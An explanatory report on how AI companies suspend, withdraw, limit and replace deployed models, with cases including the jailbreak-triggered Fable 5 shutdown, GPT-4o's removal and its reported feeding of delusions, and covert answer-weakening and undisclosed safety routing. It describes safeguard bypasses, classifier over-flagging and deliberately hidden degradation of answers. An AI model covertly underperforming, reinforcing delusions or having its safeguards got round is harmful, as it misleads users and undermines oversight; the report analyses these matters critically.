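# How AI companies suspend, withdraw, limit and replace deployed models, and how much they disclose

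## What a deployed model is and how a vendor can change it

A deployed AI model is one that customers can use, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests. The best-known products built on such models are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The model usually runs on computers that the vendor owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet without having their own copy. The vendor can therefore switch off, weaken or replace the model after release, and the people who rely on it may hear about the change beforehand, work it out for themselves, or never know.

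The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface. Users get their answers from the system, so a vendor can change those answers without changing the model.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a tenant opens a chat app, pastes in a lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The top of the screen shows the name of a model. The order of events below is simplified, since vendors arrange the steps differently and run some of them at the same time.

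The app first matches the name on the screen to a particular model. Some labels give the vendor a lot of freedom to choose that model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users who had set their menu to "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it arrived, while users who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns business customers that the model behind the "Instant" label can change as newer ones roll out.

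Vendors can also change the model behind a name in their APIs. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a stable name that the vendor can point to different snapshots over time. Google switches its aliases ending in "latest" to a new model with every release and emails developers two weeks ahead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot.

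Before the lease reaches the model, the vendor puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps, supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic updates it periodically, but the updates don't apply to the API. If a vendor added a line telling the model to keep legal answers short, the tenant would get a shorter answer the same day. The tenant might not find that line by looking up the prompt, because for its current models Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

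The next component is the safety classifier, which Anthropic describes as a smaller, automated AI system that detects when someone asks for help with a dangerous task or when the model produces a harmful output. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that these classifiers run on every request to its Fable models, the most capable ones it offers to the general public, and check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An odd paragraph in an appendix to the lease could therefore trigger a classifier even though the tenant never typed it. Classifiers of this kind usually produce a score, and the vendor decides how high the score must be before the system acts. By moving that threshold, the vendor can change which questions get an answer without changing the model's name.

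If the classifier fires, the vendor can refuse the request or send it to another, usually less capable, model, called a fallback. Software called a router makes such choices, which may depend on more than danger. OpenAI wrote in its help page for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, that ChatGPT could pass an "Instant" request to the slower "Thinking" model, sometimes without showing any trace of the thinking. Quotas also work through routing. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking.

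The router, or the user, also sets the reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI gives API developers seven settings, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Less effort brings faster answers and uses fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Tokens take computing time, so the setting affects cost as well as quality. In an app, the vendor decides how much reasoning a label like "Medium" stands for. The vendor can save money by reducing that amount, but the model then spends less time on the tenant's rent clause.

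The next step uses the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces from the text it receives. More training changes the weights. A vendor can also store them at lower precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. The model uses the weights to compute probabilities for the next token, and separate software, the sampling logic, picks one. A classifier may check the answer as it is generated and stop it partway through. The app then displays the result under the same name the tenant saw at the start.

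Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says that the router, classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, so the model's answers may still differ. It tells developers who see unexpected behaviour on a stable ID that "an infrastructure update is the most likely cause". Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change anywhere in the stack that materially affects behaviour and that the vendor does not disclose.

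### Suspending, withdrawing, limiting and replacing

A vendor suspends a model when it switches a released model off for a time, and withdraws it when it ends access for good. Vendors mostly withdraw old models, and the industry calls this retirement or deprecation. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, however, a model is deprecated from the day of the announcement, so a deprecated model may still run for months. OpenAI deprecated the first GPT-5 snapshot on June 11, 2026, for example, and set its shutdown for December 11. A recall is the removal of a released model because of a fault or danger, and it can be either a suspension or a withdrawal.

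A vendor limits a model by keeping it available but making it do less or letting fewer people use it. Examples include blocking topics, lowering effort and tightening quotas. In September 2026, Google also limited its Gemini 2.5 models by restricting them to customers who had actively used them before. Google cited capacity and stressed that the models were not deprecated.

A vendor replaces a model by having a different snapshot answer requests in its place, for instance by re-pointing an alias. A rollback is a replacement that restores the version before an update. Fallback is a borderline case, because a different model answers the flagged request. It makes more sense to count fallback as a limit, since the stronger model still answers everything else.

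An outage differs from a suspension or withdrawal because nobody chose it, but users often can't tell which has happened. According to Google, a developer who calls a retired Gemini model typically gets a "not found" error. That is a clue, but someone using an app may see only that something went wrong. A vendor that switches off a model because a government orders it to has still suspended the model, even though it didn't decide freely.

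Holding a model back before release also falls outside the four actions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of release decisions, from deploying without restriction, through deploying with safeguards, to not deploying at all. Withholding a model may deprive the public of something useful, but no business or habit depends on it yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* also recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments and update safeguards when new information emerges after release. On that view, some later limiting is part of being a careful vendor, and the open question is whether the vendor discloses it.

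### Three levels of disclosure

A vendor can disclose a change before it happens, as it happens or afterwards. It can publish a general policy in advance, as OpenAI does when it promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI allows a faster timeline where safety or compliance concerns require it. A vendor can also notify affected users at the time. After a fallback, Anthropic's apps show a notice that the model has switched and label the answer with the model that gave it. Or a vendor can explain the change afterwards, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier.

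A vendor that meets one of these standards may still fail the others. For example, an invented vendor called Marlow says in its terms of service, "At busy times we may answer some requests with a smaller model." One evening it sends a translator's request to the smaller model, while the screen still shows "Marlow 4". The translation drops a "not" from a contract clause, and the translator, who has trusted Marlow 4 with contracts for months, passes it on to a client. Marlow had published a policy that its lawyers could cite, but it didn't tell the translator about the switch at the time or explain it later.

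If Marlow's terms didn't mention the switch but a line under the answer read "answered by Marlow 4 Mini", the translator could check the text before sending it, though she could not have planned for the switch. If Marlow showed nothing and published a thorough account three weeks later, other customers would learn a lot, but the client would still have a bad contract. The original example resembles a real case. Fortune (2026) reported that one paragraph in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that answers were deliberately weakened in a way the affected user would not have seen.

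Notice also has to reach the person using the model, who may not be the vendor's direct customer. According to Anthropic, automatic fallback is off by default in the Claude API, and a blocked request returns a stop reason to the developer's software. Whether the developer's users learn of the block then depends on the developer, so they may see nothing even when the vendor has fully notified its customer.

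### Hosted models and downloaded weights

All of this assumes that the vendor, or a partner, runs the model. To recall a hosted model, the vendor changes a setting on its servers so that requests get an error or go to another model. This can take minutes, and it affects every user of those servers because none of them has a copy of the model.

Changing a deployed model is complicated mainly because several companies may host it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Safeguards can also differ between hosts. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models on its own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services to follow. In the meantime, the same request to the same model could go through a different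 filter depending on where the customer had bought access.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published as files that anyone may copy. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives priority to testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm.

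The same irreversibility protects people who download the weights, because the vendor cannot replace their copy with another model, lower its reasoning effort when demand is high or retire it. People lose that protection when they use an open-weight model through an inference host (a company that runs other developers' models and sells access to them), because the host then controls the layers around the weights.

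### The cases nobody sees

Known examples of vendors changing their models are a biased sample, because a change that nobody notices leads to no complaints, press coverage or explanation from the vendor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel. A harm must occur and be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages (an invented figure), one in 64 would enter the database.

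The translator's case would probably fail early. She may never notice the missing "not", and if she does, she is more likely to blame chance than Marlow's router.

Some kinds of action are also more likely to become known than others. Thousands of people notice within the hour when a popular model vanishes, whereas a small cut in reasoning effort may leave each user with only a vague impression that something has changed. Mengesha and colleagues rate acute, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims as the most likely to enter a database, and slow, subtle and diffuse harms as the least likely. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A list of known cases will therefore tend to overrepresent switch-offs relative to quiet adjustments. It will also overrepresent vendors that publish explanations, so a count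 of cases per company is a bad way to rank companies by candour.

None of this shows that there are many hidden cases. A lack of recorded changes is equally consistent with a vendor that changed nothing and one whose changes nobody caught. Some changes that users report also never happened. Sampling alone makes a model's answers vary between runs, so a worse answer to a repeated question may not mean that the model changed.

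## Cases in which a whole model was switched off or removed

A company that removes a whole model can't hide the removal for long, but it still decides how much warning to give and which reasons to state. The two best-documented cases differ in the warning given, the reasons stated and who made the decision. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because of a US government order, while OpenAI chose to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025.

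### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within a day, Fortune reported criticism of Fable 5 for limiting AI development work in ways its users could not see.

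The models went offline because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first member of the administration to hear of it, and the government then ran its own tests. On June 12, at President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter.

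The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. It cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers from both models and kept its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

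It is unclear who decided on the full shutdown. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order one. But an unnamed US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this single account is accurate, the nationality rule was in effect a recall order, and Anthropic did what the government wanted when it cut everyone off.

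Anthropic told the public the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave the time of the letter, the scope of the order and the company's own understanding of the cause, along with an apology to customers and its reasons for disagreeing. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. Officials said much less in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The official's version of the phone calls became public only after the models had returned.

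Anthropic published its first statement quickly, on June 12, but it was incomplete. It described the bypass as a way of finding a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and did not mention Amazon. On June 30 Anthropic published a longer account that named Amazon and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic may not have had all the details on the first evening, but its first statement made the incident seem less serious than the later account did.

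Anthropic's main argument against the recall is that removing Fable 5 protects very little if weaker, publicly available models can do the same work. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration. Axios reported that cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

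Anthropic also argued that the bypass had not reached anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer around the harmful ones, and it made this buffer larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within the buffer.

These are decent arguments, but Anthropic was judging its own product. It sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem. According to the US official, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency told the engineers that the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. However, the negative assessment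 comes from an anonymous official, and the positive one is Anthropic's paraphrase.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. If Anthropic's comparison holds, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. If such a scale had existed in June, any disagreement between the two sides would at least have had to be about particular scores.

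The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back under the same name on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This made Fable 5 a little less useful for ordinary programming than it was before the shutdown.

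### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, though no government had ordered it to. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted that day's release notes, in which OpenAI listed eight older models that it would remove when GPT-5 arrived. GPT-4o conversations would run on GPT-5 when reopened. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, with no transition period, but developers could still use them through the API.

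One of OpenAI's aims was to remove the model menu. Many people had never used it, so they stayed on GPT-4o and missed a year of improvements. With GPT-5, a router would choose a suitable model for them. That is a reasonable case for changing the default, but it doesn't explain why people who did use the menu had to lose their choice on the same day.

OpenAI reversed course almost at once. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers while the company monitored their use of it. By August 12 all paying users could select it from the menu again. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote. Another of the eight, GPT-4.5, returned only for the most expensive plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs", he wrote in the post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*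 (2025). He also conceded that suddenly removing models that people depended on in their work "was a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

In October, Altman went further and promised that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

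Altman had promised plenty of notice with individual subscribers in mind, but they got the shortest notice, at fifteen days. That is hard to call plenty by OpenAI's own standards. The company had given about three months' notice for the GPT-5 models that left ChatGPT on the same day, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). It usually promises API developers at least six months. Business and education customers who had built custom GPTs (chatbots tailored to a particular task) on GPT-4o could keep using them until April 3, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

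OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of its newer models, partly in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The second reason is weaker than it looks. Thurrott notes that only paying subscribers could select a model at that point, so most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder also points out that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

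According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported a further reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. OpenAI did not mention this in its announcement, although Altman had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users. Subscribers who read the announcement would have thought that OpenAI was removing the model just because few people used it.

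Any users who turned to the API for GPT-4o, where OpenAI had announced "no changes at this time", would not have found quite the same model. Wu reports that on February 17 OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for the version used in ChatGPT, and that by August it had not published a fixed snapshot of that version. The newest dated GPT-4o snapshot, from November 2024, was of an earlier version.

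### Removal behind a working name

Google has removed models less noticeably, by keeping the old name and redirecting its traffic to a newer model. In early May 2025 it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06, and redirected the March preview, 03-25, to it. A developer in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) quoted the launch post, in which Google wrote that the old version "now points to the most recent version" and that customers didn't need to do anything. Google had therefore disclosed the change, but most developers would assume that a name containing a date referred to a fixed model, and only those who read the launch post would have learned otherwise.

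At least one customer evidently didn't know that Google had already withdrawn the 03-25 preview. In a later thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a developer who had received an email from Google saying that the newer 05-06 preview would end on June 19 asked what would happen to 03-25, adding, "We're using it." Another user replied that 03-25 had been removed weeks before, except through Vertex, Google's service for businesses.

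Google also redirected requests for the May preview to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the answers had become worse and now resembled those of the finished model, and asked whether Google had silently switched the two. The reply confirmed the redirect. The customer had guessed correctly from the style of the output, which is harder when two versions are more alike.

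A vendor can also remove a model from one product and keep selling it in another. OpenAI took GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for programming, out of ChatGPT subscriptions but left it in the API, where customers pay by the token. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, several users complained that the newer models used up their allowance faster, and one called the change "a pricing rug pull". Others found the replacements efficient. Subscribers could still use the old model through other companies' coding tools, so in practice OpenAI had raised the price of using it.

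Sometimes a model is unavailable only because of an outage. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, many people encountered errors and downtime because demand exceeded capacity. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found that Reddit posts about that model alone rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, many from users who could not access it.

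The well-documented removals are by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The public record is too skewed for this to be evidence that xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers treat their users better.

### What abrupt removal cost

Most of what is known about the harm to businesses comes from people who wanted the models restored. On June 14, two days after the Fable order, more than a hundred technology and security executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift it. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told the publication that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of similar tools.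 The suspension shortened that head start. She also warned that bans on foreign nationals disrupt security teams, because many of their engineers are not US citizens.

These harms are plausible, but nobody quoted in the article estimated their size. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have built much that depended on it. Security teams mainly lost nineteen days of searching for flaws, which would matter a great deal if an attacker found one of those flaws first and very little otherwise.

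Foreign governments had a different complaint. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how US allies were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the US administration had issued a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable an AI system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration then made Anthropic do this to US allies. The models came back, but foreign ministries now have to allow for the possibility of another cutoff.

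*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of GPT-4o users, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, about 27% described an emotional bond, and about 6% described both. One user called losing access to GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Another wrote of a chatbot persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

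Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private disappointment into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. In the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. The language of grief showed no similar pattern. The results fit the idea that people resent a change more when somebody imposes it on them, although someone who is already angry may use both "forced" and "rights" in the same post. Lai treats the result as an association and the finding from the 31 posts as suggestive.

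The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who liked GPT-5, or didn't notice the switch, had little reason to use the hashtag. So the 27% applies only to the protesters, and is not an estimate of the share of ChatGPT's users who had an emotional bond with the model.

Wu studied 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to account for its decisions, for example by disclosing and explaining major changes, and 42% asked for continued access. Another 12% asked for a fairer transition, which includes longer notice, and 1% asked for compensation or some other specific remedy.

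If those figures are right, many protesters cared as much about how OpenAI had treated them as about getting the model back. But GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, did the main coding. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, not of demands, using 200 posts and one human coder.

Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, even though users had fifteen days' notice then and none in August. Notice didn't prevent the protest and may even have helped people to organise, but by February the loss was also permanent. Platformer describes a smaller example from Anthropic, which shut off three Claude 3 models in 2025, two months after announcing their retirement. About 200 people still came to a mock funeral in San Francisco. Notice gives people time to test a replacement and move their work, but they may still dislike the new model.

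Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of Reddit posts about OpenAI before and after each major release. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release in their data. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and the new model's worse performance were among those that grew most. OpenAI had introduced a new model, removed the old ones and turned on a router at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the anger each change caused. The negative share rose more, by 16 points, after DeepSeek released R1, although DeepSeek had removed nothing.

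Researchers disagree about how to interpret the attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 comparison of Japanese and English comments, includes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English speaker who wanted the old model back because the new one contradicted itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That seems too sweeping, given Lai's finding that a sizeable minority wrote about their work. The same paper relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the protest a reason for concern. Even if that is true of some users, they still suffer when the model disappears overnight.

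### Leaving a flawed model available

Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI wrote in a post that Willison quotes that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI still restored the model for paying users in August 2025 and kept it available for another six months, though from September it could reroute their sensitive conversations to other models.

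There was a case for bringing GPT-4o back, because some users said it had helped them through depression or kept them alive, and a sudden loss can harm the people a company is trying to protect. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI persona of her own, told the Wall Street Journal that she feared the shutdown could lead to suicides. Nobody can say how common either outcome is until researchers follow such users over time.

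The case against GPT-4o rests on reports of serious harm. By February 2026 a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count has to be weighed against how widely the model was used. GPT-4o was the default in the world's most popular chatbot for well over a year, so many cases would have involved it even if it were no worse than its rivals.

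OpenAI's compromise is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because only paying subscribers could go back to the model, and paying doesn't make a person less vulnerable. If low use was the real reason for the final retirement, there was no need for a short notice period. If danger was an important reason, short notice makes some sense, since each extra month would have prolonged the risk. But then OpenAI should have told users that the model may feed delusions, so they could look back at their own conversations with that in mind.

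Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 available while it dealt with the bypass. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, and that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases. The first point is surely right. A vendor that waited for a flawless model would never release anything, so it has to decide how serious a flaw must be before it withdraws a model. Platformer, whose author discloses having a partner at Anthropic, suggests that vendors give several months' notice unless a model risks catastrophic harm. Under that rule, OpenAI should have waited in August 2025. The rule would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger was serious.

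In the table, notice runs from the announcement to the loss of access.

| Action | Notice | Stated reason | Time to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, August 7, 2025 | None | GPT-5 would choose the right model automatically | Same day; Altman called the sudden removal a mistake within days |
| Google redirects the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May preview, May 2025 | None; announced with the new version | Customers would get an improved model | Given in the launch post, though some customers missed it |
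| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 13, 2026 | 15 days; 64 days for custom GPTs of business and education customers | Better successors and low use | Same day as the announcement; the press reported the safety concern about two weeks later |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | None | A US export-control order | Same day; fuller account after 18 days |

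## Cases in which a model stayed available but was limited or switched

A vendor can also keep showing a model's name while weakening some of its answers or having another model write them. Vendors sometimes lower quality by accident, but in the three best-documented cases they limited the model on purpose: Anthropic with Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI with ChatGPT in September 2025 and with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

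### Fable 5's hidden limit

When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, it visibly fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about building frontier AI models, including questions about the software for large training runs and the design of AI chips, Fable 5 would instead keep answering under its own name, but less effectively. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

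Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. It could use a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal computations to shift its behaviour in a particular direction. Or it could train a small set of extra weights and apply them only to flagged requests. In the same passage, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also said that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make some answers less helpful.

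Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so it seems to have mattered a lot to a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and made all the flagged requests, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the real share was probably lower, but it could still have been high enough to affect a research project.

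In the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, but is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the customers most willing to break that rule were the ones Anthropic least wanted to help.

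AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about people who use AI to work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

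Making the limit visible would answer only some of these objections. Howard's applies equally to an open refusal, and Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Neyshabur's objection depends on how accurate the classifier was. Anthropic says the classifier narrowly targets frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But a medical lab training its own large model needs some of the same software as Anthropic's rivals, and under the hidden limit the lab could not have found out whether the classifier had flagged it.

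By June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic had apologised and revised the system card. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards take time to get right because they must withstand probing. Invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly, it said, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with few false positives. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result.

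Anthropic had disclosed the limit in advance, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. By design, it did not tell users when the limit affected them. It explained the limit soon afterwards, but promised notices only for future requests and did not offer to tell customers which answers it had already weakened. The hidden version ran for a few days at most, because the US government's order took Fable 5 offline on June 12, but a team that had used the model to write training code on June 9 might still be running that code.

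According to the revised card, early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which produced what looked like distress in its output. Anthropic found the problem before launch and reports that the released version caused no increase in apparent distress. This is a further reason for caution about this kind of limit, because a developer that interferes with a model's internal workings can evidently do more damage than it intended, and outsiders who don't know about the interference can't look for the damage.

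### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI gave some warning of its change to ChatGPT. On September 2, 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to one of its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

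Users discovered on September 27 that the routing had begun. An investigation posted on X used technical data from ChatGPT to show that gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented, was answering messages meant for other models. The next day, a user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which examines 48 exchanges with a chatbot persona named Nexus. The data recorded which model wrote each reply, so Lex could compare the messages that triggered a switch with those that didn't.

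Many of the triggers looked harmless. The selected model, GPT-5, answered when Lex typed "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when Lex typed "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". The data show that OpenAI was switching models, including for at least some messages with no sign of distress. Lex concluded that the router reacted to any emotional or personal language, and called the evidence irrefutable, but it is too weak to establish this because it comes from one user with one persona, and the router may have taken earlier messages into account as well as the wording of the last one. The Decoder reported that other users had got similar results, and that there appeared to be another model for requests that might involve something illegal.

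Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 with a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety router that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router worked one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

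Lex accused OpenAI of stretching a policy about acute distress to cover ordinary emotion. The accusation is only partly fair, because the September 2 post mentioned acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. Still, few readers would have expected the policy to cover a compliment to a chatbot.

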